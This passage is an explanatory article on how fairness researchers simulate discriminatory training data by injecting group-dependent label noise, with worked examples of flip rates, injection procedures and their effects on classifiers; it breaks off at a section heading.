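# Simulating discrimination in training data with group-dependent label noise

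## Biased labels and the reason for making them artificially

A machine learning model that sorts people, for instance into good and bad credit risks, learns from past cases with recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are wrong more often for one group than for another, the model can learn the errors and repeat them in new cases. Researchers who study this problem often create it on purpose. They take a dataset, treat its recorded outcomes as correct, change some of them at a rate that depends on group membership, and observe how this affects the models and the methods meant to repair them. The altered outcomes are usually called group-dependent label noise.

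### How a model learns from labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to a class, here one of two. To build one, a developer collects examples. Each example has features, such as an applicant's education and years of work, and a label, which records the answer the developer wants to predict, such as whether the applicant is suitable for the job. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features with as little error as possible. Logistic regression, a common method, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of the positive class (the label coded as 1). It compares these probabilities with the labels, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error barely falls. The finished classifier predicts the positive class for everyone whose probability passes a threshold,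 often 0.5.

This procedure does not check whether the labels are correct. It gives wrong labels the same weight as right ones, and a rule that reproduces them is scored as a success. Random errors tend to average out over many examples because no feature predicts them, but errors concentrated in one group do not, because any feature that reveals the group also helps predict the errors. Suppose recruiters rejected a third of the well-qualified women whom they would have hired had those women been men. Their files would then show women being rejected more often than equally qualified men, and the algorithm would give being a woman a negative weight.

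Deleting the column for sex does not fix this. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) attributes the failure to "redundant encodings", meaning that other features can be used to predict the missing attribute. These features are called proxies, and *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives names on résumés and browsing histories as examples. The sensitive attribute is the variable that divides people into the groups being compared, such as sex or race. Label bias is error in the labels that affects those groups differently.

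### Where biased labels come from

In a well-documented case, American health systems used commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The software predicted health care costs instead of illness. Because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, so a cost label understates how ill Black patients are. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

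An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the fault. As *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the software predicted costs equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because they could also compare the costs with direct signs of illness, which few datasets include.

Many American courts use risk assessment tools, of which COMPAS is the best known, to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Criminal justice data usually do not record this, so developers use rearrest as the label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with the same arrest record, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because heavier policing makes each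 offence more likely to lead to arrest. A model trained on arrests will still rate them as more likely to be arrested again, which is correct but misleading as an estimate of whether they will commit another crime.

The size of the distortion depends on the arrest rate, the share of offences that end in an arrest. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys to estimate this rate for different groups and crimes, then divides the number of arrests by the rate to estimate the number of offences. In a hypothetical example where the arrest rate is 10% in one group and 5% in another, ten arrests would correspond to 100 offences in the first group and 200 in the second.

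The direction of the error in arrest labels can depend on the crime. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. But in their analysis of about 3.5 million violent incidents from 16 US states, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape once the state was taken into account, and generally arrested White offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery. Much of that gap arises because arrest rates are lower where Black people make up a larger share of offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police there may put fewer resources into the less serious violent crimes against Black victims, and that communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less. An experimenter imitating arrest data therefore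 has to choose a crime before choosing which group's labels to corrupt.

Employers' past decisions are an obvious choice of label for training hiring software, but experiments give strong evidence that employers treat similar applicants differently. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications with randomised characteristics to jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance that the employer made contact by 2.1 percentage points relative to a distinctively white one. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 individual companies as discriminating against Black applicants. A dataset of hiring decisions could therefore contain many errors of this kind or very few, depending on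 which company it came from. The experiment measures the average size of the effect, but it cannot show which rejected applicants would have been contacted under another name.

### Label bias and selection bias

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that the tool, since abandoned, marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. Its models had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Dastin does not report what served as the label, so although the tool is often cited as an example of biased labels, it is unclear whether past recruiters judged women unfairly. The shortage of women in the data is selection bias, a separate defect that concerns who appears in a dataset rather than how they are labelled.

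In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a model to choose which recipients to audit for fraud, and it falsely accused thousands of parents. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) note in *How to be fair?* that the model's training data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been quicker to report people of other nationalities. They treat this as selection bias, because fraudulent non-Dutch residents may have been included in the data while fraudulent Dutch residents were missed.

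Suppose that 10 out of 100 non-Dutch parents have committed fraud. If officials put all 100 in the file but wrongly record 10 honest parents as fraudsters, the file has label bias and its fraud rate is 20%. If every label is right but the file holds all 10 fraudsters and only 40 of the 90 honest parents, the rate is also 20%. The group's base rate, the share of its members with the positive label, has doubled in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from it which fault is present. Correcting the first file means changing 10 labels, while correcting the second means adding the 50 missing honest parents.

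Favier and colleagues formalize this distinction. Under label bias, the features and group sizes stay the same, but each label may change with a probability that depends only on the person's group and true label. Under selection bias, the labels stay the same, but a person's group and label determine their chance of remaining in the data. Real datasets can have both. Label bias may be the greater concern. In experiments on seven datasets, Ceccon and colleagues found that leaving members of the disadvantaged group out of the training data did less harm than is commonly supposed, while label bias combined with proxies could do far more.

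### Four measures of fairness

Researchers assess how much harm a biased model does by comparing its predictions across groups. Four measures recur in this literature. The table gives invented results for a classifier that screens job applicants, where the positive class, "qualified", is a benefit. The advantaged group is the one the bias spares or favours.

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
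|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Truly qualified | 50 | 40 |
| Qualified, and predicted to be | 40 | 24 |
| Truly unqualified | 50 | 60 |
| Unqualified, but predicted qualified | 10 | 12 |

Demographic parity requires that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) must equal P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group. Here the rates are 50 in 100 and 36 in 100, a gap of 14 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues object to this measure on two grounds. A firm could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. And a perfect classifier would violate it whenever the groups' base rates differ, as they do here (50% and 40%).

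Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate, the share of truly positive people who are predicted positive, to be the same in both groups. With Y for the true label, Ŷ for the prediction and A for the group, this means P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1). The rate is 40/50, or 80%, for the advantaged group and 24/40, or 60%, for the disadvantaged group, so qualified members of the disadvantaged group are 20 percentage points less likely to be predicted positive.

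Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates, measured among people who truly belong to the negative class (Y = 0). The rates here are 10/50 and 12/60, both 20%, so the classifier passes. Equalized odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal, so the classifier fails because its true positive rates differ. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, measure the failure by the larger of the two gaps, here 20 points.

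Which error matters more depends on whether a positive prediction benefits or harms the person. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends equal opportunity when it brings a benefit such as a job, because the error to avoid is wrongly withholding that benefit, and predictive equality when it brings a harm. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) considers a harmful positive decision, detaining a defendant before trial. Predictive equality then means that, among people who would not have committed a violent crime if released, courts detain each racial group at the same rate.

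All of these measures except demographic parity need the true label, so label bias does a second kind of damage by distorting them. Suppose that the 16 qualified applicants whom the classifier turned down in the disadvantaged group also appear in the records as unqualified, because earlier recruiters misjudged them too. An analyst who trusts the records will count 24 qualified people in that group, all of them accepted, and calculate a true positive rate of 100%. The gap is still 20 points, but it now seems to favour the disadvantaged group. This example is deliberately extreme. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) gives a milder one, in which a classifier has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups on the corrupted labels, but 50% in one group and 67% in the other on the correct labels.

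### Making the errors on purpose

In a real dataset, nobody has a list of those 16 applicants. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), Jiang and Nachum assume for their method that true, unbiased labels exist, but acknowledge that in general they have no access to them. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers on fairness often concede that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. It also notes that without true labels, any correction depends on assumptions about what the right labels would have been.

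In the long-running debate over COMPAS, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data from Broward County, Florida, to conclude that meeting formal fairness criteria can substantially reduce public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, respond that rearrest data magnify racial disparities, so a fairness constraint that seems to sacrifice accuracy may instead correct a distortion. They also note that there are reliable figures on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. Neither side therefore has the labels that would settle the matter directly.

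Experimenters can avoid this problem by starting with labels they are willing to treat as correct and deliberately introducing errors. They set aside part of the dataset for testing and leave its labels unchanged. In the training data, they change some labels at a chosen rate, for example by turning a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels into negative ones. They train one model on the original labels and another on the altered ones, which serve as the experiment's observed labels. If they are studying a repair method, they train a third model on the repaired data. They then test all the models on the same cases. The difference between the first two models' results is the damage done by the errors, and the third model's results show how much of that damage the repair has undone. Because the experimenters know which labels they changed, they can also count how many the repair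 corrected.

Researchers have also made this comparison in other ways. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues kept the real rearrest records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies and simulated the unobserved offending behind them under a range of assumptions. *ABCFair* (2024) uses a dataset that comes with both biased and unbiased labels, and calls for more such datasets. Deliberately corrupting labels is attractive partly because it requires neither a model of unobserved behavior nor a rare dataset, and because it lets researchers set the amount of bias.

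Simulating biased labels requires trustworthy labels to start from. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), who built software for experiments of this type, warn in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* that real training data can rarely be assumed to be free of bias. They strongly recommend synthetic data, generated by a known rule, to anyone who doesn't thoroughly understand the biases in the real dataset. If the original labels are already biased, the experiment measures the effect of adding new errors to old ones, and a model that perfectly matches the "correct" test labels will also reproduce the old errors.

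## Ways of injecting group-dependent label noise

To add noise to trusted labels, an experimenter must decide whose labels to change, in which direction and how often. Papers describe these decisions in different terms, and two procedures with the same noise rate can produce biases of different sizes or even opposite directions. Expressing each procedure as flip rates for each group and direction makes them comparable.

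### Flip rates and four kinds of noise

Let Y be the original label, Ỹ the observed label and A the group. Each group g has two flip rates:

ε+ = P(Ỹ = 0 | Y = 1, A = g)

ε− = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0, A = g)

The rate ε+ is the chance that a true positive ends up with a negative label, and ε− is the chance that a true negative ends up with a positive one. If a share π of the group is truly positive, the group's observed base rate is

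π′ = (1 − ε+)π + ε−(1 − π)

Here (1 − ε+)π is the share of the group who are truly positive and keep their positive label, and ε−(1 − π) is the share who are truly negative but are labeled positive. The share of the group's labels that are wrong is ε+π + ε−(1 − π).

Wang and colleagues require ε+ + ε− to be less than 1 in every group. If the two rates add up to 1, truly positive and truly negative people are equally likely to get a positive label, so the label gives no information about the true class. If they add up to more than 1, a positive label is evidence that the person is truly negative.

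Uniform noise, also called random or symmetric noise, flips labels at the same rate for every group and class. It still affects comparisons between groups. At a rate of 0.2, base rates of 40% and 30% become 44% and 38%, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write uniform noise as P(Ỹ) = P(Y), meaning that the base rate stays the same. But uniform flipping satisfies that equation only when the base rate is 50%.

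Class-dependent noise has different rates for positives and negatives, but the rates are the same in every group. In a simple example, *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) relabels a randomly chosen 20% of the nines in a set of handwritten digit images as fours. The training data contain 5,842 fours and 5,949 nines, so about 1,190 labels, or 10% of the whole set, are wrong.

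Under group-dependent noise, error rates differ between groups and usually between classes too. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) compares uniform noise, which flips every training label with the same probability, with group-dependent noise that corrupts up to 60% of the labels in minority subgroups and leaves all others clean. The paper presents the latter as an overlooked challenge. That may be true of research on spurious correlations, but fairness researchers have injected label errors into only one group for years.

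With feature-dependent noise, the chance of an error also varies among people of the same group and true class. For example, recruiters might misjudge qualified women with a career break more often than other qualified women. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues count group-dependent noise as feature-dependent, since group membership is itself a feature. The distinction is useful because group-dependent noise in the narrow sense is random once group and class are fixed. Wang and colleagues make that assumption explicit and give the example of a disease that doctors diagnose less reliably in women. Under their model, every woman with the disease has the same chance of a missed diagnosis, regardless of how obvious her symptoms are.

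### Positive bias and balanced bias

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues defined two procedures whose only parameter is the noise rate τ. They call the group that receives positive labels "protected", even when those labels favour it.

Positive bias works as follows:

1. Choose the positive class, the protected group and τ.
2. For each member of the protected group, set the label to positive with probability τ, whatever it was before.
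3. Leave everyone else's label alone.

The procedure is meant to imitate cases like that of courts classifying African-American offenders as high risk more often than white offenders. In that example, the positive label, "high risk", is harmful. If the positive label were a job offer, the same steps would favour the protected group.

Balanced bias changes the labels of both groups:

1. Choose the positive class, the protected group and τ.
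2. For each member of the protected group, set the label to positive with probability τ.
3. For each person outside it, set the label to negative with probability τ.

The modeled selection process prefers men, so more men get the job and more women are rejected. Men are the "protected" group here.

Suppose 1,000 people are split into two groups of 500, each with a base rate of 40%, so each group has 200 true positives and 300 true negatives. Suppose also that τ is 0.2 and that all random counts equal their expected values.

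Under positive bias, the procedure selects 100 members of the protected group and sets their labels to positive. Of these labels, 40 were already positive, so only the other 60 become wrong. The protected group now has 260 recorded positives, a base rate of 52%, while the other group stays at 40%. Although τ is 20%, only 60 of the 1,000 labels, or 6%, are wrong.

Balanced bias does the same to the protected group and also selects 100 people from the other group and labels them negative. Of those, 60 were already negative and 40 lose a positive label. This leaves the other group with 160 recorded positives, or 32%, compared with 52% in the protected group. In total, 100 labels are wrong, or 10%.

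The general formulas follow from the flip rates. In the protected group, ε+ is 0 and ε− is τ, so a base rate of πP becomes

πP′ = πP + τ(1 − πP) = (1 − τ)πP + τ

In the other group, balanced bias makes ε+ equal to τ and ε− equal to 0, so a base rate of πO becomes

πO′ = (1 − τ)πO

Let Δ be the original gap, πP − πO. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the gap after balanced bias:

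πP′ − πO′ = (1 − τ)Δ + τ

With Δ = 0 and τ = 0.2, this is the 20-point gap between 52% and 32%. The procedure shrinks any existing gap before adding τ, so if the protected group started 25 points behind, a τ of 0.2 would bring the groups exactly level. Positive bias leaves πO unchanged, so the resulting gap is Δ + τ(1 − πP), or 12 points in the example.

The share of wrong labels also depends on the size of the groups. If the protected group makes up a share q of the dataset, the expected share is

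positive bias: qτ(1 − πP)

balanced bias: τ[q(1 − πP) + (1 − q)πO]

When the groups are equal in size and in base rate, balanced bias always corrupts a fraction τ/2 of the labels. Most real datasets don't meet these conditions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used a dataset on internet advertisements in which the protected group makes up 76% of the records and has a base rate of 34%. Positive bias with τ = 0.2 corrupts about 10% of the dataset's labels. In their dataset on the biodegradability of chemicals, the protected group makes up 15% of the records and has a base rate of 5%, so the same bias corrupts about 3%. Results reported "at 20% noise" can therefore involve very different amounts of label error.

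### Setting a label and flipping it

Both procedures set a label to a chosen value, whereas flipping turns a positive label negative and a negative label positive. A reader could easily confuse setting with flipping, since Oliveira e Silva and colleagues first describe their method as "altering the label" with a certain probability and only later specify that they set it.

In the 1,000-person example, suppose an experimenter selects the same 100 members of the protected group but flips their labels. The 60 negatives become positive, as before, but the 40 positives now become negative. The group then has 200 + 60 − 40 = 220 recorded positives, a base rate of 44% instead of 52%. Flipping makes 100 labels wrong instead of 60, but it shifts the base rate only a third as much because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

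The procedures differ more as τ grows. At τ = 0.5, setting labels to positive raises the group's base rate to 70%, while flipping them makes them pure noise with a base rate of 50%. At τ = 1, setting makes every label positive, while flipping reverses every label and gives a base rate of 60%.

When ε+ and ε− both equal τ, the observed base rate is π′ = (1 − 2τ)π + τ. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

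π′ − ½ = (1 − 2τ)(π − ½)

For any τ below 0.5, flipping both classes at the same rate moves the group's base rate part of the way towards 50%. When τ = 0.2, a base rate of 40% rises to 44%, and one of 70% falls to 62%. If the positive class is a benefit, the noise raises the first group's recorded success rate and lowers the second's. A base rate of 50% does not change, although a fifth of the group's labels are wrong.

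Wang and colleagues ran an experiment of this type on Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They flipped 30% of women's labels in each class and left men's labels clean. According to Ceccon and colleagues, about 11% of the women and 31% of the men in Adult earn more than $50,000. Flipping 30% of the women's labels raises the share of women recorded as earning that much to about 35%, above the men's share. The noise therefore makes women's labels much less reliable, but it also makes women appear more likely than men to have a high income.

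*GFLC* (2025) still uses only equal noise on both classes. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) sets the noise by group and class on a fraud-detection dataset, and tests three versions: equal noise on both classes, noise on positives only and noise on negatives only. According to *GFLC*, the results with noise on both classes were very similar to those with noise on negatives only. The rarity of fraud would explain this. If 100 of 10,000 customers are fraudsters, flipping 10% of each class creates 990 false fraud labels and hides only 10 real ones, which is almost the same as adding noise to negatives only.

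### Flipping only the disadvantaged group's positives

The simplest way to make sure that the injected errors harm a particular group is to take positive labels away from its members and change nothing else. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, define this as "labeling bias", in which the positive class is a benefit such as a loan or a college place:

1. Draw examples from the population.
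2. Give each example its true label.
3. For each member of the disadvantaged group whose label is positive, change it to negative with probability ν, independently of the others.

Their ν is ε+ for the disadvantaged group, and the other three flip rates are zero. With ν = 0.2 in the 1,000-person example, 40 of the disadvantaged group's 200 positives become negative. The group's base rate falls from 40% to 32%, and 4% of all labels are wrong.

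Blum and Stangl distinguish these errors from ordinary unpredictability. In their model, even the best possible classifier is wrong about a share η of people, because two applicants with identical features may have different true labels. The labels it fails to predict are still correct, and only the changes in step 3 count as label errors.

They also combine the procedure with selection bias, which comes first. The experimenter discards some of the disadvantaged group's true positives and true negatives, keeping each class with its own probability, and then mislabels some of the remaining positives as negative. Suppose the group has 200 positives and 300 negatives, and the experimenter keeps half of the positives and all of the negatives. This lowers the base rate from 40% to 25%. Applying ν = 0.2 then turns 20 of the 100 remaining positives into negatives, leaving 80 positives among 400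 people. The base rate is now 20%, half its original value, although only 5% of the group's remaining labels are wrong, because most of the fall comes from discarding positives.

Ceccon and colleagues use the same one-sided flipping and vary its rate, the "flip factor" f, from 0 to 1. At f = 1, every positive label in the disadvantaged group becomes negative. They corrupt both the training data and the validation data, which developers use to tune a model.

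One-sided flipping can lower a group's base rate only as far as zero. If only 5% of a group is positive, even f = 1 changes only 5% of its labels, whereas positive bias with a large τ could change nearly all of them. When positives are few, chance also has a noticeable effect on how many labels change. Flipping each of 200 labels independently with probability 0.2 changes 40 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6 across runs. Flipping a fixed share of the labels avoids that variation, though which people are affected still depends on the draw.

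### A separate rate for every group and class

Wang and colleagues use a general procedure in which the experimenter sets every flip rate separately:

1. Split the clean dataset at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Choose ε+ and ε− for each group.
3. For each training example, look up the person's group and label. Flip the label with probability ε+ if it is positive and ε− if it is negative.
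4. Leave the test labels unchanged.

Positive bias, balanced bias and one-sided flipping are special cases. The table shows their effect on the 1,000 people from the earlier example, with every non-zero rate set to 0.2. The procedure targets group 1.

| Procedure | Group 1: ε+, ε− | Group 2: ε+, ε− | Observed base rates | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 44% and 44% | 20% |
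| Class-dependent noise (positives only) | 0.2, 0 | 0.2, 0 | 32% and 32% | 8% |
| Positive bias | 0, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 52% and 40% | 6% |
| Balanced bias | 0, 0.2 | 0.2, 0 | 52% and 32% | 10% |
| One-sided flipping of positives | 0.2, 0 | 0, 0 | 32% and 40% | 4% |
| Both classes flipped in one group | 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 44% and 40% | 10% |

The number of corrupted labels is a poor guide to how much discrimination an experiment simulates. Uniform noise corrupts the most labels but produces no gap, and one-sided flipping produces a gap of 8 points while corrupting the fewest.

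The general procedure can also handle more than two groups. On COMPAS data, Wang and colleagues set separate noise rates for white men, black men, white women and black women (for black women, ε− was 0.55 and ε+ was 0.25). They describe the rates as a diverse set and do not derive them from any estimate of real errors.

When the noise has four or more free parameters, it is hard to see which group it harms. On Adult, Wang and colleagues set ε+ to 0.15 and ε− to 0.45 for women, and ε+ to 0.55 and ε− to 0.35 for men. If the positive class is the higher income, these rates raise women's recorded share of high earners from about 11% to 50% and men's from 31% to 38%, which reverses the gap. If it is the lower income, the recorded shares of high earners are about 20% for women and 58% for men, so the gap almost doubles.

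The second reading appears to be right. In their experiment on women's labels, Wang and colleagues report accuracy, true positive rates and false positive rates that imply that 89% of women and 69% of men are positive. These figures match the shares with the lower income. On that reading, almost half of the men's labels in the main experiment are wrong. The same four numbers would have simulated the opposite bias if the researchers had coded the classes the other way round.

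### A penalty on an underlying score

Many labels come from a number and a cut-off. A student passes with a high enough mark, and a bank approves a loan above a certain credit score. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, imitate discrimination in such cases by lowering the number before applying the cut-off. They generate synthetic people, using these steps for what they call measurement bias on the label:

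1. Generate each person's group A, with A = 1 for the disadvantaged group, and features such as salary and neighbourhood.
2. Combine the features into a score S, with some random variation.
3. Compute a penalised score, S − βA + N, where β is the penalty and N is random noise with a mean of zero.
4. Set the cut-off at the mean of the penalised scores.
5. Derive the true label by comparing S with the cut-off, and the observed label by comparing the penalised score with it.

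Because the cut-off is the overall mean of the scores after the penalty, increasing β changes the supposedly correct labels as well as the errors. Suppose that two equally large groups have the same bell-shaped distribution of scores, that the penalty is half a standard deviation and that there is no added noise. The penalty lowers the overall mean, and therefore the cut-off, by a quarter of a standard deviation. About 60% of each group is then truly positive, compared with 50% if the cut-off were at the original mean. The observed base rate is also about 60% in the advantaged group, but it is about 40% in the disadvantaged group because about a third of that group's true positives have lost their label. Baumann and colleagues chose the mean to keep either group from having almost entirely positive or negative labels.

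The number of labels changed by the penalty β depends on how many people have scores just above the cut-off, so β is not itself a flip rate or a share of wrong labels. The noise is also feature-dependent, since the penalty changes the labels of qualified people who barely clear the cut-off but not of those with very high scores.

Baumann and colleagues simulate what they call historical bias with a very similar penalty, but subtract it from S itself. The disadvantage is then real, as when social barriers have lowered women's incomes and the label correctly records the lower income. With measurement bias, the true outcome is unaffected and only the record is wrong. Only measurement bias is strictly label noise, although the two can leave very similar patterns in a dataset.

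Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, brought the method to real data. They need a dataset that still contains the number behind the label, and compute a biased score

Sb = S − βl × A × scale + N

where scale is half the distance between the highest and lowest observed scores. Dividing the range in this way lets them run βl from 0 to 1 on any dataset. The noise N has its own intensity, βn, which they also multiply by the scale.

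One of their datasets contains the final grades of 649 students on a Portuguese course, with a pass mark of 10 and boys as the disadvantaged group. If the grades run from 0 to 20, the scale is 10, and βl = 0.3 takes 3 points off every boy's grade. Without noise, boys who scored 10, 11 or 12 now fail, and those who scored 13 or more still pass. Legast and colleagues set βn to 0.1 for this dataset, which on the same scale gives noise with a standard deviation of one point. The noise also applies to girls, so some students of both sexes near the pass mark change from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

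They also used records from the Open University, where the only outcomes are fail, withdrawn, pass and distinction. They assigned a number to each outcome and doubled βn to 0.2 because these scores are coarser. Without noise, a penalty on such a short scale would push either all or none of the disadvantaged students with a plain pass below the threshold.

### Flipping the cases a model ranks highest

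Most datasets do not include an underlying score, but an experimenter can estimate one. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Centric Fairness*, do this in a procedure that they call "informed label flipping":

1. Train a classifier on the original dataset.
2. Use it to give each person a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to be positive.
3. Take all the true negatives in one chosen group and rank them by score.
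4. Choose a bias rate r, and change the labels of the top share r of this list to positive.

Within the chosen group, r is the average value of ε−. Once the classifier is trained, however, each individual's chance of an error is either 0 or 1, depending on which side of the cutoff their score falls on. A different classifier could rank people differently and so select different cases.

In the 1,000-person example, r = 0.2 would flip 60 of the group's 300 negatives to positive and raise its base rate to 52%. Positive bias with τ = 0.2 gives the same figures, so readers cannot tell from the base rates and the number of wrong labels which procedure an experimenter used. Positive bias scatters the 60 errors at random among the negatives, whereas informed flipping mislabels the 60 people who most resemble true positives. Their features therefore fit their new labels, which [changes what a model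 can learn from them](#).

De Vos and colleagues applied the procedure to data on 7,032 customers of a telecoms company, where a positive label means that the customer left and customers with high predicted scores can get an offer to stay. Before any flipping, about 27% of the chosen group had left, against 26% of the other group. According to the class shares they report, flipping raised the chosen group's recorded rate to about 45% with r = 0.25, 63% with r = 0.50 and 82% with r = 0.75. Even at r = 0.75, the procedure makes only about 27% of all labels wrong, because it flips only the chosen group's negatives.

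## How flipped labels change a trained model

A classifier trained on flipped labels estimates how often people with given features receive a positive label, rather than how often they are truly positive. Favier and colleagues proved that if flips depend only on group and true class, the first rate is a linear function of the second within each group. We can use this function to tell who loses a positive prediction, as long as the model can infer which group a person belongs to.

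### From the true chance to the observed chance

Let p be the true chance that a member of a group with certain features is positive. The earlier formula for a group's observed base rate also gives such a person's observed chance of a positive label:

p′ = (1 − ε+)p + ε−(1 − p)

With enough data, a model learns p′ instead of p. If it accepts people whose p′ is above 0.5, they need a true chance above

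(0.5 − ε−) / (1 − ε+ − ε−)

Suppose the positive class is "qualified" and only positives are flipped, with ε+ = 0.2. Then p′ = 0.8p, and the true chance needed for acceptance rises from 0.5 to 0.625. An applicant with a true chance of 0.6 now has an observed chance of 0.48 and is rejected, while an identical applicant from the unaffected group is accepted. At ε+ = 0.5, even an applicant who is certain to be qualified has an observed chance of only 0.5, so the model accepts nobody in the group. Flipping negatives instead lowers the true chance needed, to 0.375 when ε− = 0.2 and ε+ = 0.

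The number of people affected depends on how many have true chances near the cut-off. The table shows an invented group whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| ε+ | True chance needed | Share accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.556 | 44% | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 38% | 61% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.714 | 29% | 49% | 8% |
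| 0.4 | 0.833 | 17% | 31% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The group's true positive rate falls faster as ε+ increases. It drops by 14 percentage points when ε+ rises from 0 to 0.2, and by another 30 when ε+ rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

If both flip rates are 0.2, a cut-off of 0.5 on the observed chance still corresponds to a true chance of 0.5, because the flipping pulls every chance towards 0.5 but moves none across it. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives general conditions under which noise leaves the best classifier unchanged, and equal flip rates below one half satisfy them. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's labels in both classes on Adult, so the noise would not have changed any decision by a model that learned p′ exactly and used a cut-off of 0.5. The noise can change decisions at other cut-offs. With both flip rates at 0.2, a cut-off of 0.3 on the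 observed chance corresponds to a true chance of about 0.17.

### Ranking and certainty

The slope of the line is 1 − ε+ − ε−. If the two rates add up to less than 1, the slope is positive, so within a group, a person with a higher true chance also has a higher observed chance. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves a similar result for some kinds of noise whose rates vary with the features, provided the two rates add up to less than 1 for every person.

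A model can rank people correctly and still make useless decisions. In their main experiment on Adult, Wang and colleagues set ε+ to 0.55 and ε− to 0.35 for men, so every man's chance of an observed positive label is between 0.35 and 0.45. If the positive class is the lower income, as their figures imply, a model that learned these chances exactly would rank men correctly but predict a high income for all of them, because every chance is below 0.5.

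Flipping labels at different rates in each group changes how members of one group rank against members of the other. With ε+ = 0.2 in one group only, a member of that group with a true chance of 0.7 has an observed chance of 0.56 and ranks below someone from the other group with a true chance of 0.6. Favier and colleagues point out that correcting the scores is equivalent to using a different cut-off for each group. In this example, a cut-off of 0.4 for the affected group would restore the original decisions. Calculating that cut-off requires the flip rates, which an experimenter knows but an analyst of real data usually does not. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that, without these rates, the best classifier can be recovered from noisy labels only when there are two balanced classes.

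Flipping also limits how certain a prediction can be, because p′ always lies between ε− and 1 − ε+. In an invented dataset by Favier and colleagues, the share of men with a positive label is 0 for those with a bachelor's degree, 3/4 for those with a master's and 1 for those with a doctorate. For women, the shares are 0, 1/2 and 2/3. If sex makes no difference once the degree is known, flipping a third of women's positive labels would produce this pattern, in which even women with a doctorate have only a two-thirds chance of an observed positive label.

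If the features completely determine the true label, every p is 0 or 1, and the corresponding chances of observing a positive label are ε− and 1 − ε+. Flip rates below one half then change no decisions at a cut-off of 0.5. Classifying clear images of handwritten digits comes close to this case, but predicting income or reoffending does not. The same flip rate can therefore do much more harm on a hard prediction task than on an easy one. Real models also depart from the formula. A large neural network can memorise individual wrong labels, and logistic regression can only approximate a curve that levels off at 0.8.

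The straight line does not apply when an experimenter flips the negatives that a model ranks highest, as De Vos and colleagues did, because ε− then depends on the features. Suppose the model ranks perfectly and the group's true chances are spread evenly, as in the table. Flipping the top 20% of negatives makes every label above a true chance of about 0.55 positive and leaves the labels below it unchanged. The cut-off stays at 0.5 because a good model already accepted everyone whose label was flipped. Flipping 20% of negatives at random would lower the cut-off to 0.375.

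### Recognising the group

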